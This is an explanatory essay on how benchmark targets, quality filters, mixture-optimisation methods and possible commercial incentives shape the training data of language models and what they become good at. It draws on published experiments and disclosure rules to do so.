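# How commercial incentives in choosing training data shape what AI models are good at

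## How training data is chosen and where revenue enters

A large language model learns to predict how text continues by training on a very large body of text. Chatbots, coding assistants and the AI agents that now do office work run on such models. A model's strengths depend partly on the training data its developer chooses. Developers discard much of the text they collect, decide how much of the rest should be mathematics or Swahili, and pay specialists to write exercises in selected subjects.

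Most leading developers are companies, and they expect some abilities to earn more than others. A domain is a part of the training data, or a kind of task, grouped by subject, format or language. Its commercial value is the revenue a developer expects from improving its models in that domain. Programming has a high commercial value, while a language with few speakers, most of them poor, has a low one. Commercial value may explain why models are strong in some domains. For that to be true, expected revenue must affect which data developers select, and the selection must affect what the model can do. Either could happen without the other. A company might select data to increase revenue but find that they make no difference to the model, or data might matter a great deal while engineers choose them for reasons unrelated to sales.

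### From the crawl to the finished model

Models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce its loss. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. A low loss does not guarantee useful answers, so developers also measure models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them.

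Much of the raw text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the public collection Common Crawl at around 250 billion pages gathered since 2008, with another 3 to 5 billion added each month. Developers remove duplicates, adult sites and personal information, and many then run a program called a quality filter. In the survey's terms, the filter combines a utility function, which scores each document, for instance by the probability that it is a Wikipedia article, with a selection mechanism, which uses the score to decide what to keep, for instance everything above 0.9. Choosing Wikipedia as the standard is a judgement about what text is worth having, and the filter applies that judgement to billions of pages.

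Mixing comes next. A filter settles whether a document stays; mixing settles how often the model sees it. Each domain receives a mixture weight, its share of the training tokens. If the weights are w₁ to wₖ and the average losses in the domains are L₁ to Lₖ, pretraining lowers the weighted sum

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

so that an error in a domain with a weight of 0.1% counts a hundredth as much as the same error in a domain with a weight of 10%. The weights do not settle everything, because training in one domain can improve another, an effect known as transfer. Nor is a weight the same thing as a quantity of text. Suppose that a language has 10 billion usable tokens and a developer wants it to fill 1% of a run of 15 trillion. The run then needs 150 billion tokens of that language, and the model must read the same text fifteen times.

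Towards the end of pretraining, developers often switch to a smaller and richer selection of data, a step called annealing or midtraining. In post-training, they train the model on demonstrations, human preferences and scored tasks. The scored tasks come from reinforcement-learning (RL) environments, which developers build or buy. These are simulated workplaces or problem sets in which the model makes attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a bug in it. The model edits the code, and a grader, in this case a set of automatic tests, scores the attempt. Training then reinforces whatever the successful attempts had in common. Some developers also feed successful attempts back into midtraining as ordinary text, so a task bought for post-training can affect midtraining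 too.

Revenue could enter through the choice of objective. Albalak and colleagues define data selection as a function that turns a raw collection into a final dataset so that a model trained on it does as well as possible on some objective. The definition does not specify the objective, and in their account somebody decides the model's intended use before data is selected to serve it. In practice the objective is usually a target benchmark, the test on which a developer tries to raise scores when choosing data. An engineer can tune a mixture to raise a coding score without considering revenue, because any commercial decision came earlier, when somebody chose coding scores as the target. But people also adopt benchmarks out of habit, for prestige or because they are easy to score, so a benchmark-driven mixture is not necessarily revenue-driven.

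### The Llama 3 mixture

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July 2024, gives an unusually full account of these choices. The largest model was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Roughly 50% of the mixture was general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The multilingual share comes to about 1.25 trillion tokens, which is a large total but a small amount per language if divided among all the world's languages other than English.

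Meta's team decided by experiment how much of each kind of data to use. They trained several small models on a candidate mixture, used the results to predict how a large model would do on it, and repeated this for other mixtures. They then trained a larger model on the best candidate and checked it against key benchmarks. They set the multilingual share by balancing scores on English tests against scores on multilingual ones. They also built a classifier to sort web pages by subject, and cut back subjects they considered over-represented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. Another step deleted lines that recurred too often. The team checked by hand and saw that it was also deleting good text, but they kept the step because benchmark scores improved.

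They had a method for judging small specialised datasets that used less computing power. They took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained it on 40 billion more tokens with the new dataset given 30% of the weight, and checked how its scores changed. This method can measure a dataset's value only if a benchmark covers its subject, so text from a field without one would look worthless however much the model learned from it.

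The paper contains a direct experiment on the link from data selection to competence. Annealing the 8-billion-parameter model on practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks raised its scores by 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by 6.4% on the harder MATH. The gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. A choice of data can therefore matter a good deal for a small model and hardly at all for a large one, so every experiment on small models should be interpreted with care. The paper offers very little evidence for the link from revenue to data selection. Its stated reasons for selecting data are benchmark scores and the over-representation of some subjects, and it names entertainment as a subject to cut back, though entertainment has a market.

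### What developers disclose now

Disclosure of this kind has become rarer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the team rewrote the indicators and changed the list of companies in between. Still, most of the companies scored in both years lost points, including Meta, which lost 29. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

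One indicator in the index covers the composition of training data by domain. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the material behind the index, lists this information as proprietary and withheld to protect the company's competitive advantage. This is mild evidence that the data mixture affects how good a model is, since a company that guards its mixture from competitors presumably believes that it does. The entry doesn't show which domains the mixture favours.

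Two laws now require developers to disclose some information about their training data, but only about its sources. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, describe the languages covered, and state whether they used customers' data or AI-generated text. They do not have to give the "exact mix and composition of data sources". They report the data's size by ticking one of three boxes, and the top box for text covers anything over 10 trillion tokens. Maynard, who compared 11 of the summaries, found that the developers of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters all ticked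 the top box. The form's section on data processing covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, but expressly excludes selection meant to make a model more capable.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), which has applied since January 2026, lists twelve items that developers must disclose. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and the number of data points, for which "general ranges" are enough. Mixture weights are not on the list. One item is a description of how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, which is the closest either law comes to requiring developers to state a motive. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reviewed the first documents that OpenAI and Anthropic posted under the rule and found that neither company had identified specific datasets.

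The European summaries are not much more informative:

- OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names a single public dataset, Common Crawl. Where the form requires a list of websites, OpenAI gives kinds of website, such as patent repositories and government resources.
- Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes private datasets in "educational materials, scientific reasoning, and mathematics" and a spread of languages representative of the internet.
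- Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions a deliberate inclusion of smaller languages such as Basque and Breton, without a share for any of them.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these summaries on 242 points, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* applies it to new summaries as they appear. The lab gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets an A and an A+, so a developer can do much better with the same form. But the form doesn't require developers to disclose mixture weights, so even a perfect summary could omit them all.

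Outsiders have tried to infer a model's training mixture from its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur most often in a sample of text, so the order of the merges gives evidence of what the sample contained. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) studies Llama 3, whose tokenizer adds 27,744 merges to an older list from OpenAI, and estimates that the text used to create the additions was 48.5% non-English and 30.2% code. Meta's own figures for the model's training data were 8% multilingual and 17% code. Both sets of figures could be right, since Meta was extending a vocabulary and had no reason to use the same proportions for that as for training the model. But treating the tokenizer estimate as the training mixture would have overstated the multilingual share about sixfold.

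### Other reasons why a model may be weak in a domain

Suppose that a model writes good Python and bad Yoruba. Low commercial value could be the reason. It has three rivals.

A model may be weak in a language because little digital text exists to train on. Such languages are called low-resource, and giving their text more weight in training cannot add to what speakers have written. Scarcity is a good explanation if the developer has already used every decent page several times. It is a poor one if the developer filtered out usable pages or gave them less weight than it usefully could have. But scarcity can itself depend on commercial value, because developers can spend money to produce more text. OpenAI states that it generates artificial data for domains and languages where specialised data is scarce. A shortage in a profitable domain is likely to prompt someone to fill it, while the same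 shortage elsewhere may last. In that case, scarcity is partly a result of low commercial value and not a fully separate explanation.

A domain may also lag because its checkability is low, meaning that it is hard to tell correct answers from wrong ones quickly and reliably. Automatic tests can check a computer program in seconds, whereas an expert needs an afternoon to judge a research proposal, and a second expert may disagree. Post-training on scored tasks needs a grader, so domains without good graders may lag no matter how much revenue they would bring in. Separating this effect from that of revenue requires cases of lucrative work that is hard to check, or of work that is easy to check but earns little.

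A model may also be weak at some work because the work is intrinsically hard, in which case it would stay weak even with more text and a perfect grader. In RL training, this difficulty can show up as the model failing every attempt, so that the scores carry no information about which approach was better. For this reason, several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. Developers can test for intrinsic difficulty by adding a modest amount of data or practice and measuring again. A large gain from a small addition is strong evidence against it. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, since the added data may have been bad or too little.

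These explanations can all be true at once, and the factors behind them tend to occur together. For example, people with money to spend on AI subscriptions also write a lot of web text. The most informative comparison would therefore be between cases that differ only in revenue, with roughly the same amount of available text, ease of checking answers, and difficulty. An example would be two related languages with similar amounts of text but very different markets. Real cases only approximate this.

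### Inferring motives

Researchers can show how training data affects a model by changing the data and publishing the results, but these open experiments cannot show why a closed laboratory chose its data. No public study links a leading developer's revenue forecasts to how heavily it weights different training data, so outsiders have to infer its motives from its purchases, statements and products.

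Developers' statements are the easiest evidence to find and the weakest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 presents the model as an advance in "coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving", as one would expect from a company that sells to employers. But those strengths could also come from training on tasks that are easy to check, or from transfer between skills, rather than from a commercial plan. According to OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, the company worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real-world knowledge work, so that its models would assist better with those tasks. This is stronger evidence because it connects a purchase of data to a use that customers pay for, even though it doesn't mention revenue. Anthropic's inclusion of Basque and Breton is evidence against a commercial motive, since neither language is likely to bring in much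 income, but nobody can tell how serious the effort was without knowing the languages' share of the training data.

Purchases are better evidence because they cost money. One founder of a company that makes RL environments told Barber and Denain that "labs index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". The founder sees what laboratories order, but not how they weight the data in training. Even the orders are an incomplete guide, because laboratories do some of this work themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. The remark also combines two competing explanations, that laboratories choose tasks for their commercial value and that they choose tasks whose results are easy to check. The founder's own example, routine office software work, is both lucrative and easy to score, so it cannot separate the two. Mathematics is a more useful test because its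 answers are among the easiest to check, yet one interviewee thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and another said that they transfer less well to other abilities. If both are right, being easy to check is not enough to sustain demand for a task.

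## What web quality filters and optimised mixtures favour

The best training data depends on which benchmark a developer is targeting. Research groups have measured how much it changes between targets in open experiments on publicly available text. Most of their models had only about a billion parameters, and their targets were standard research benchmarks. The results can therefore show how a target shapes the training data and how that data shapes a model's abilities, but not whether developers choose targets for revenue.

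### Sorting the web into subjects

Common Crawl has no subject labels, so its users cannot easily tell how much of it concerns medicine or football. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebOrganizer, a tool that assigns each page one of 24 topics, such as health or religion, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or news article. The team used a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, to label a sample of pages, trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels, and ran them over 200 billion tokens of cleaned English web text. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of this text and product pages 11.5%, while science and technology together made up 4.1%.

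The labels are coarse. One topic covers mathematics, physics, biology and engineering, and the "industrial" topic ranges from mining to agriculture. A developer who balances data by these labels cannot give more weight to number theory without also giving more to biotechnology.

### RegMix

Nobody can train a full-size model on every possible mixture of 24 topics. Wettig and colleagues relied on a shortcut that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RegMix*. It has four steps:

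1. Draw several hundred random mixtures and train a very small model on each. Liu and colleagues trained 512 models of about a million parameters. They drew the mixtures around the natural proportions of the data, so that a domain with very little text would not receive a weight it could never fill in a large run.
2. Measure every small model on the target and fit a formula that predicts the result from the mixture weights. The simplest formula is linear: predicted loss = a₀ + a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ. Each coefficient estimates how much extra text from one domain helps or hurts. A set of decision trees, which can also capture interactions between domains, predicted better.
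3. Apply the formula to a vast number of new mixtures without training anything. A million predictions take less than ten seconds. Liu and colleagues averaged the 100 best mixtures.
4. Train the large model on the result.

The method assumes that if one mixture beats another for small models, it also does so for large ones. Liu and colleagues checked this on 64 models with a billion parameters, each trained on 25 times as many tokens as the small ones. The predicted ranking of the 64 mixtures had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. They ranked the mixtures by loss on ordinary web text, which tracked most of their benchmarks closely.

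Later work gives less reason to trust small models as a guide to the best data mixture for large ones. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, show cases in which the ranking of domains reverses when the amount of training data grows tenfold. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, found a correlation of only 0.73 between million-parameter and billion-parameter models, but about 0.9 once the small models had at least 15 million parameters. They also found from the RegMix code that its "1M" models are closer to 15 million parameters, which would explain RegMix's good result. Meta also extrapolated from small models when it set the Llama 3 mixture, so commercial developers may face the same kind of error.

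### Two benchmarks, two selections

Wettig and colleagues optimised data mixtures for two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to physics. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. For each set of labels, the team trained 512 models with 50 million parameters each and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on the correct answers. They capped each domain at 6.5 times its natural share so that the text would not run out. Training all 512 models took about twice as much computing time as training a single billion-parameter model.

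The two benchmarks called for very different reading:

| Share of training tokens (%) | Natural | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.0 | 5.1 |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 1.1 | 16.5 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 0.1 | 12.3 |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 |
| Tutorials (format) | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 |

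The share of science in the MMLU mixture is 6.4 times the natural share. This is close to the limit, so the share might have been larger without it. The HellaSwag mixture favours tutorials, which makes sense because many of the benchmark's scenes come from the how-to site WikiHow.

The team then trained billion-parameter models on these mixtures. Choosing topics for MMLU raised the MMLU score from 30.3% to 32.3% but lowered HellaSwag from 57.5% to 52.7%. Choosing topics for HellaSwag raised HellaSwag to 60.1% and left MMLU almost unchanged at 30.1%. The MMLU changes are small, and random guessing scores 25%, but the drop of almost five points on HellaSwag is harder to dismiss. None of the rival explanations can account for it, because the models were the same size and read the same amount of text from the same crawl, HellaSwag's difficulty did not change, and both benchmarks are multiple-choice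 tests that are equally easy to score. The score fell because the model read less of the text that helps with HellaSwag.

### The subjects inside a quality filter

A quality filter changes the mixture of subjects if pages on some subjects tend to score higher, even when it has no explicit rule about subjects. Wettig and colleagues measured this effect for two leading open filters, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. FineWeb-Edu uses a small model trained to reproduce Llama 3 70B's ratings of web pages for educational value. DCLM uses a very simple classifier trained to recognise text that resembles a reference collection, most of which is conversations with GPT-4.

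FineWeb-Edu nearly quadrupled the share of science and technology, to 15.8%, and more than doubled the share of health. It cut entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. The DCLM filter also favoured science, but less strongly, and it left entertainment slightly above its natural share. It nearly tripled the share of creative writing, which FineWeb-Edu reduced.

Filtering with FineWeb-Edu raised average accuracy over nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%. To find out how much of this gain came from a change in the mix of topics and formats, researchers built another training set with the same mix as the filtered data, but picked pages at random within each topic and format instead of by score. The model trained on it reached 53.8%, so the change in mix accounted for 84% of the gain.

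The same experiment gave a different result for the DCLM filter. The filter raised the average to 55.1%, but matching only its topic and format shares raised it to 52.8%, or 35% of the gain. Most of this filter's benefit therefore comes from picking better documents within a subject, so not every quality filter works mainly by favouring certain topics.

The measured gain also depends on which benchmarks are averaged. Three of the nine, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, consist of school science questions, and they account for about 93% of FineWeb-Edu's total gain. The average on the other six rose only from 54.0% to 54.3%. Scores fell on HellaSwag, from 57.5% to 56.0%, and on two tests of physical and social common sense. With a different set of nine benchmarks, the same filter could have looked useless. The DCLM filter's gain was more evenly spread, with about 63% coming from the science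 tests.

The drop in the HellaSwag score was avoidable. When the team kept FineWeb-Edu's scores but set the shares of topics and formats to suit both MMLU and HellaSwag, the HellaSwag score rose to 62.5% and the overall average to 56.2%. Both filters also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, which a developer who looked only at the benchmark average would not notice. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 12.1 without a filter to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu and 14.0 with DCLM.

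Neither filter has an obvious commercial slant. Both cut product pages by more than half, and FineWeb-Edu halved the share of finance and business. Money could still play a part in such choices, because the text that makes a model commercially successful is not necessarily about commerce. But these two filters' preferences come from a request for educational pages and a set of GPT-4 conversations, not from a sales forecast. A company could use the same method to build a filter that favoured tax advice. Wettig and colleagues conclude that "data quality" depends on the choice of downstream tasks, so choosing the tasks largely determines which subjects are favoured.

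### Protecting the domain that does worst

RegMix needs a target, and a domain that contributes nothing to it can lose almost all its weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that an optimised mixture may leave some domains underrepresented and the model poor at them. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier method that works without a target benchmark.

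It begins with a small reference model, trained on some default mixture. The reference model's loss in each domain, R₁ to Rₖ, is a rough measure of how predictable that kind of text is. A second small model then trains on the objective

w₁(L₁ − R₁) + w₂(L₂ − R₂) + … + wₖ(Lₖ − Rₖ)

where L₁ to Lₖ are its own losses. The training procedure adjusts the model to make this sum small while adjusting the weights to make it large. Weight therefore flows to whichever domain is furthest behind the reference. Using the gap instead of the raw loss keeps the procedure from pouring text into domains that no model can predict well. At the end, the researchers average the weights over the whole run and train the large model with them.

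In DoReMi, Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the training mixture for one with 8 billion. The data came from the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. The new mixture improved the large model's predictions in every domain, including the many whose share of the data fell. Papers from the preprint server arXiv fell from 10.5% of the mixture to 0.4%, and general web pages rose from 11.2% to 60.6%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tests rose by 6.5 percentage points.

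The share of the mixture given to a collection of philosophy papers rose from 0.27% to 2.7%. This was possible only because the Pile lists the collection as a separate domain. If the papers had been filed under general academic writing, the procedure could not have detected that the model was falling behind in philosophy. The weights are also not very stable. With a larger pair of small models, they favoured a different collection of web text, and Yuan and colleagues found that they swing widely during training.

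Protecting the worst domain seems to lower average performance only slightly. When Liu and colleagues compared methods on billion-parameter models, RegMix averaged 47.3% over 14 benchmarks, DoReMi 46.8%, and the Pile's hand-picked weights 45.1%. The comparison slightly disadvantages DoReMi, because Liu and colleagues adapted its published weights to a smaller set of domains. Even so, a developer with no commercial reason to prefer one domain would give up about half a point by choosing DoReMi over RegMix. Earning far more from some domains than from others is a reason to use a different objective altogether.

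### An example with unequal values

A simple calculation shows what such an objective could do. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any laboratory. Suppose there are two domains, and that the loss in domain k falls with its mixture weight according to

Lₖ = cₖ · wₖ^(−0.3)

where cₖ measures how hard the domain is. The developer attaches a commercial value vₖ to each domain and minimises v₁L₁ + v₂L₂, with weights that add up to 1. At the best mixture, moving a little weight from one domain to the other must bring no gain. That requires vₖcₖwₖ^(−1.3) to be the same in both, so the weights are proportional to (vₖcₖ)^(1/1.3).

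If the two domains are equally hard but one is worth 100 times as much as the other, the lucrative domain gets about 97% of the data and the other about 3%, since 100^(1/1.3) is about 34.5. Loss in the neglected domain is about 2.9 times that in the lucrative one. Compared with an even split, loss is 18% lower in the lucrative domain and 137% higher in the other. On these terms, this is the right decision for the developer because the lucrative domain counts for so much more. With a value ratio of 10 to 1, the split would be about 85% to 15% and the loss ratio would be 1.7. A rule that protects the worse-off domain would ignore the values and split the data evenly.

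Several assumptions drive the result:

- The developer knows the values, and revenue depends directly on loss.
- There is enough text to fill any weight without repetition.
- The exponent of 0.3 is the same in both domains. With an exponent of 0.1, the weights would be even more lopsided, but the loss ratio would be only about 1.5.
- Loss can keep falling towards zero, whereas real text has a floor below which no model can go.
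- There is no transfer between the two domains.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the model learned a tenth as much about the neglected domain from a token of the lucrative domain as from one of the neglected domain's own tokens, the loss ratio at the same weights would drop from 2.9 to about 1.8. In the DoReMi results, cutting arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4% should, by the formula, have multiplied the loss on arXiv papers by about 2.7, but the loss fell. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text needs few examples, and that the rest benefits from transfer. Liu and colleagues likewise found that for most domains in the Pile, a domain's own weight is a poor guide to its loss. One exception was a set of generated mathematics problems, where the relation was close to the kind of curve used here. The example is therefore best read as a bad case, which a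 domain approaches when little else in the training data resembles it.

### How Olmo 3 set its mixture

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built a full-size open model whose larger version has 32 billion parameters. The team first chose tests, giving priority to science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code. They then used a method related to RegMix, which Chen and colleagues describe in detail. They trained models with 30 million parameters on different data mixtures, used a separate formula to predict the loss on each task, and looked for the mixture with the lowest average predicted loss across all tasks.

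An average like this hides a judgement about how much each subject matters. Chen and colleagues used 52 tasks and counted the parts of a benchmark separately, such as its versions in different programming languages. A subject that test-makers have divided into many parts therefore counts for more than a subject with a single test, and a subject with no test doesn't count at all. The weights can behave as they do in the two-domain example even if nobody puts a price on anything.

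The final mixture contained 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76.1%, academic documents 13.6%, code 6.9% and mathematical web pages 2.6%. To reach those shares, the team repeated the code about three times and the mathematics more than four times, while leaving out about two thirds of the web pages in their pool. Within the web pages, the optimiser strongly favoured science and software development. Compared with natural proportions, the new web mixture improved a billion-parameter model's predictions on most of the 54 tasks and made them slightly worse on 13.

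The team also tested directly what a change of target does. They optimised three further mixtures, for general question answering, mathematics and code, and trained a billion-parameter model on each. The figures are losses on the correct answers, in bits per byte of text, so lower is better:

| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
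| Optimised for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Optimised for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Optimised for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Optimised for all three | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Each specialised mixture did best on its own target, as expected if the choice of target determines what a model is good at. But each also beat the natural proportions on the other two targets. The mixture for question answering achieved about half of the possible improvement in code, and the mixture for mathematics achieved more than four fifths of it. Subjects that aren't targeted evidently lose much less than the two-domain example implies, at least when they benefit from similar text. The table doesn't cover abilities outside these three groups, and some abilities do get worse, as with the five-point drop on HellaSwag in the WebOrganizer experiments.

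Scarcity limited the optimiser in two ways. The team avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times, so a field with a billion tokens of text could fill at most about 0.1% of the mixture, however valuable it was. That may be too little for a model to learn much from. The team also left small sources out of pretraining on principle and kept them for midtraining. But a shortage of favoured text can help the subjects an optimiser does not favour. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the limit on repetition step by step, the weight of software development rose and that of literature fell. Literature had owed part of its share to the shortage of more useful text, an advantage that a developer who can pay for more text about software would remove.

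Midtraining favoured the same targets even more. About 19% of its 100 billion tokens came from dedicated mathematics datasets and 20% from code. The team compared 25 sources of mathematics in 80 trial runs. They built one dataset by generating 100 similar problems from each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. In a trial run, this data raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and lowered the MMLU score by about two.

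None of these decisions required a revenue forecast, and some fit one poorly. Among programming languages, the optimiser favoured Python over Java. Java runs a great deal of corporate software, but most of the code benchmarks in the Olmo 3 suite use Python. The optimiser played no part in excluding other human languages. The team kept only English web pages, so their mixture offers no evidence about other languages, which need their own filters.

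A non-profit therefore arrived at much the same emphasis on science, mathematics and code that one might attribute to a company's hopes of profit, which makes a code-heavy mixture weaker evidence of a commercial motive. Commercial incentives could still have influenced the mixture indirectly. The Olmo team compares its models with those of Meta, Google and Alibaba on many of the benchmarks that those companies report. If companies helped to make coding tests standard because coding sells, a non-profit trying to match their results would still have followed their priorities.

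## What a model learns from a domain with a small share of its data

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found conditions in which their models learned almost nothing from a domain below a certain share of the training data, even after very long training, but learned much of what was there at a slightly larger share. Methods for setting mixture weights mostly assume, as the two-domain example did, that giving a domain slightly less weight makes the model only slightly worse at it. If real domains have such thresholds, a developer who trims an unprofitable subject to make room for a profitable one could lose nearly all of the model's competence in the unprofitable one.

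### The biography experiment

Nobody can count exactly how often a given fact appears on the web, so Gu and colleagues built a dataset of short biographies of made-up people. Each biography gives a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a degree subject and an employer. A program chose every value at random, so knowing a person's university didn't help predict their employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, the program shuffled its five sentences and chose one of five wordings for each. To test a model, the researchers gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only an exact answer, which a model would get by guessing 0.4% of the time.

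They mixed the biographies into web pages selected by the FineWeb-Edu filter and trained models of the Pythia family, a set of open research models, with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. This is what a 70-million-parameter model learned about 320,000 people from 32 billion tokens of training, averaged over three runs:

| Biographies' share of the mixture (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
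| 10 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 7.3 |
| 35 | 27.5 |
| 40 | 40.4 |
| 45 | 58.1 |

With a 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million people, the jump was steeper. Accuracy stayed near zero at shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, then reached about 80% at a share of 40%. As model size increased with the share held fixed, accuracy also stayed near zero up to some size and then climbed quickly past 60%.

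To test whether the models needed more time, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model sixteen times longer at a 20% share. Accuracy was still near zero after each biography had come up some 3,000 times. At high shares, halving the share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, as one would expect. Below a 40% share, the training needed rose much faster. At a 25% share, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

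The result isolates the effect of a domain's share of the data unusually well. The model had plenty of text about every person, the answers were trivial to check, and the same model learned the same facts when their share was higher. It also had enough capacity to store them. The five values amount to about 46 bits per person, or 15 million bits for all 320,000 people. Earlier experiments cited by Gu and colleagues found that a model can store roughly two bits per parameter, which would be 140 million bits here. The biographies would have taken up about a tenth of that.

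Memorising birthplaces is a narrow skill, so the team also tested a calculation. They took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line between two points. They found the same kind of threshold. Above it, a model that had seen less than 5% of the possible problems solved 60% of new ones, so it had learned a procedure rather than a list of answers. Another test asked for the largest of 30 numbers. The examples made up less than 0.02% of the mathematical text, yet a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy when that text filled half the mixture. A tiny share can evidently be enough to teach a single procedure that many examples illustrate. The biographies needed a large share because it was spread across hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts.

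### The knapsack argument

Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a knapsack problem, in which a bag of limited size must be filled with the most valuable items. The bag stands for the model's capacity, M, measured in bits. Training lowers the loss over the whole mixture, so an ideal learner would use each bit where it lowers that loss the most.

Suppose that biographies have a share r of the mixture and that each fact comes up with frequency p within them. A bit spent on the biographies then lowers the total loss by r·p. Suppose also that the loss on web text falls with the capacity devoted to it, as C + A·M^(−α). When all the capacity is going to web text, one more bit spent there lowers the total by (1 − r)·αA·M^(−(α+1)). The biographies are worth learning only if

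r·p > (1 − r)·αA·M^(−(α+1))

The jump is sudden because all the facts are equally common, so if one is worth storing, the rest are too. For small shares, the condition simplifies to a critical share proportional to 1/(p·M^(α+1)).

The critical share therefore falls faster than the model grows. The team estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. To check this, they made some invented people much more common in the training data than others and recorded the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80% for each model size. The measured exponent was 1.152. With these two exponents, the critical share is 14 to 19 times lower for a model ten times as large and 200 to 370 times lower for a model a hundred times as large. The 1.28 million biographies that needed between 30% and 40% of the mixture at 410 million parameters would need about 2–5% at 4.1 billion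 and 0.1–0.3% at 41 billion.

Those projections are rough. When applied to the 70-million-parameter result, the same formula gives a threshold of about 12–18% for the 410-million-parameter model, whose data covered four times as many people, but the actual threshold was above 30%. The argument also describes an ideal learner that has finished training, and doesn't explain how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, would reach that state.

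Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of that process in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They added artificial tasks, such as comparing or adding made-up symbols, to the pretraining data of models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. In small models, each rare example changed parameters that common text also used, and common text undid the change before the next example arrived. The models also learned less when the same number of examples came in fewer, larger batches spaced further apart. This could explain why 3,000 exposures had so little effect, since the model may have repeatedly learned and forgotten the same people. Huang and colleagues caution that other mechanisms probably also contribute, and that they did not test larger models or models trained for much longer.

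### How often scarce text can be repeated

A developer can bring a small domain closer to its threshold by repeating its text, but after enough repetition the model begins to memorise the exact documents and gets worse at predicting new text from the same domain. The biography experiment avoided much of this problem by rewording every biography each time it was repeated.

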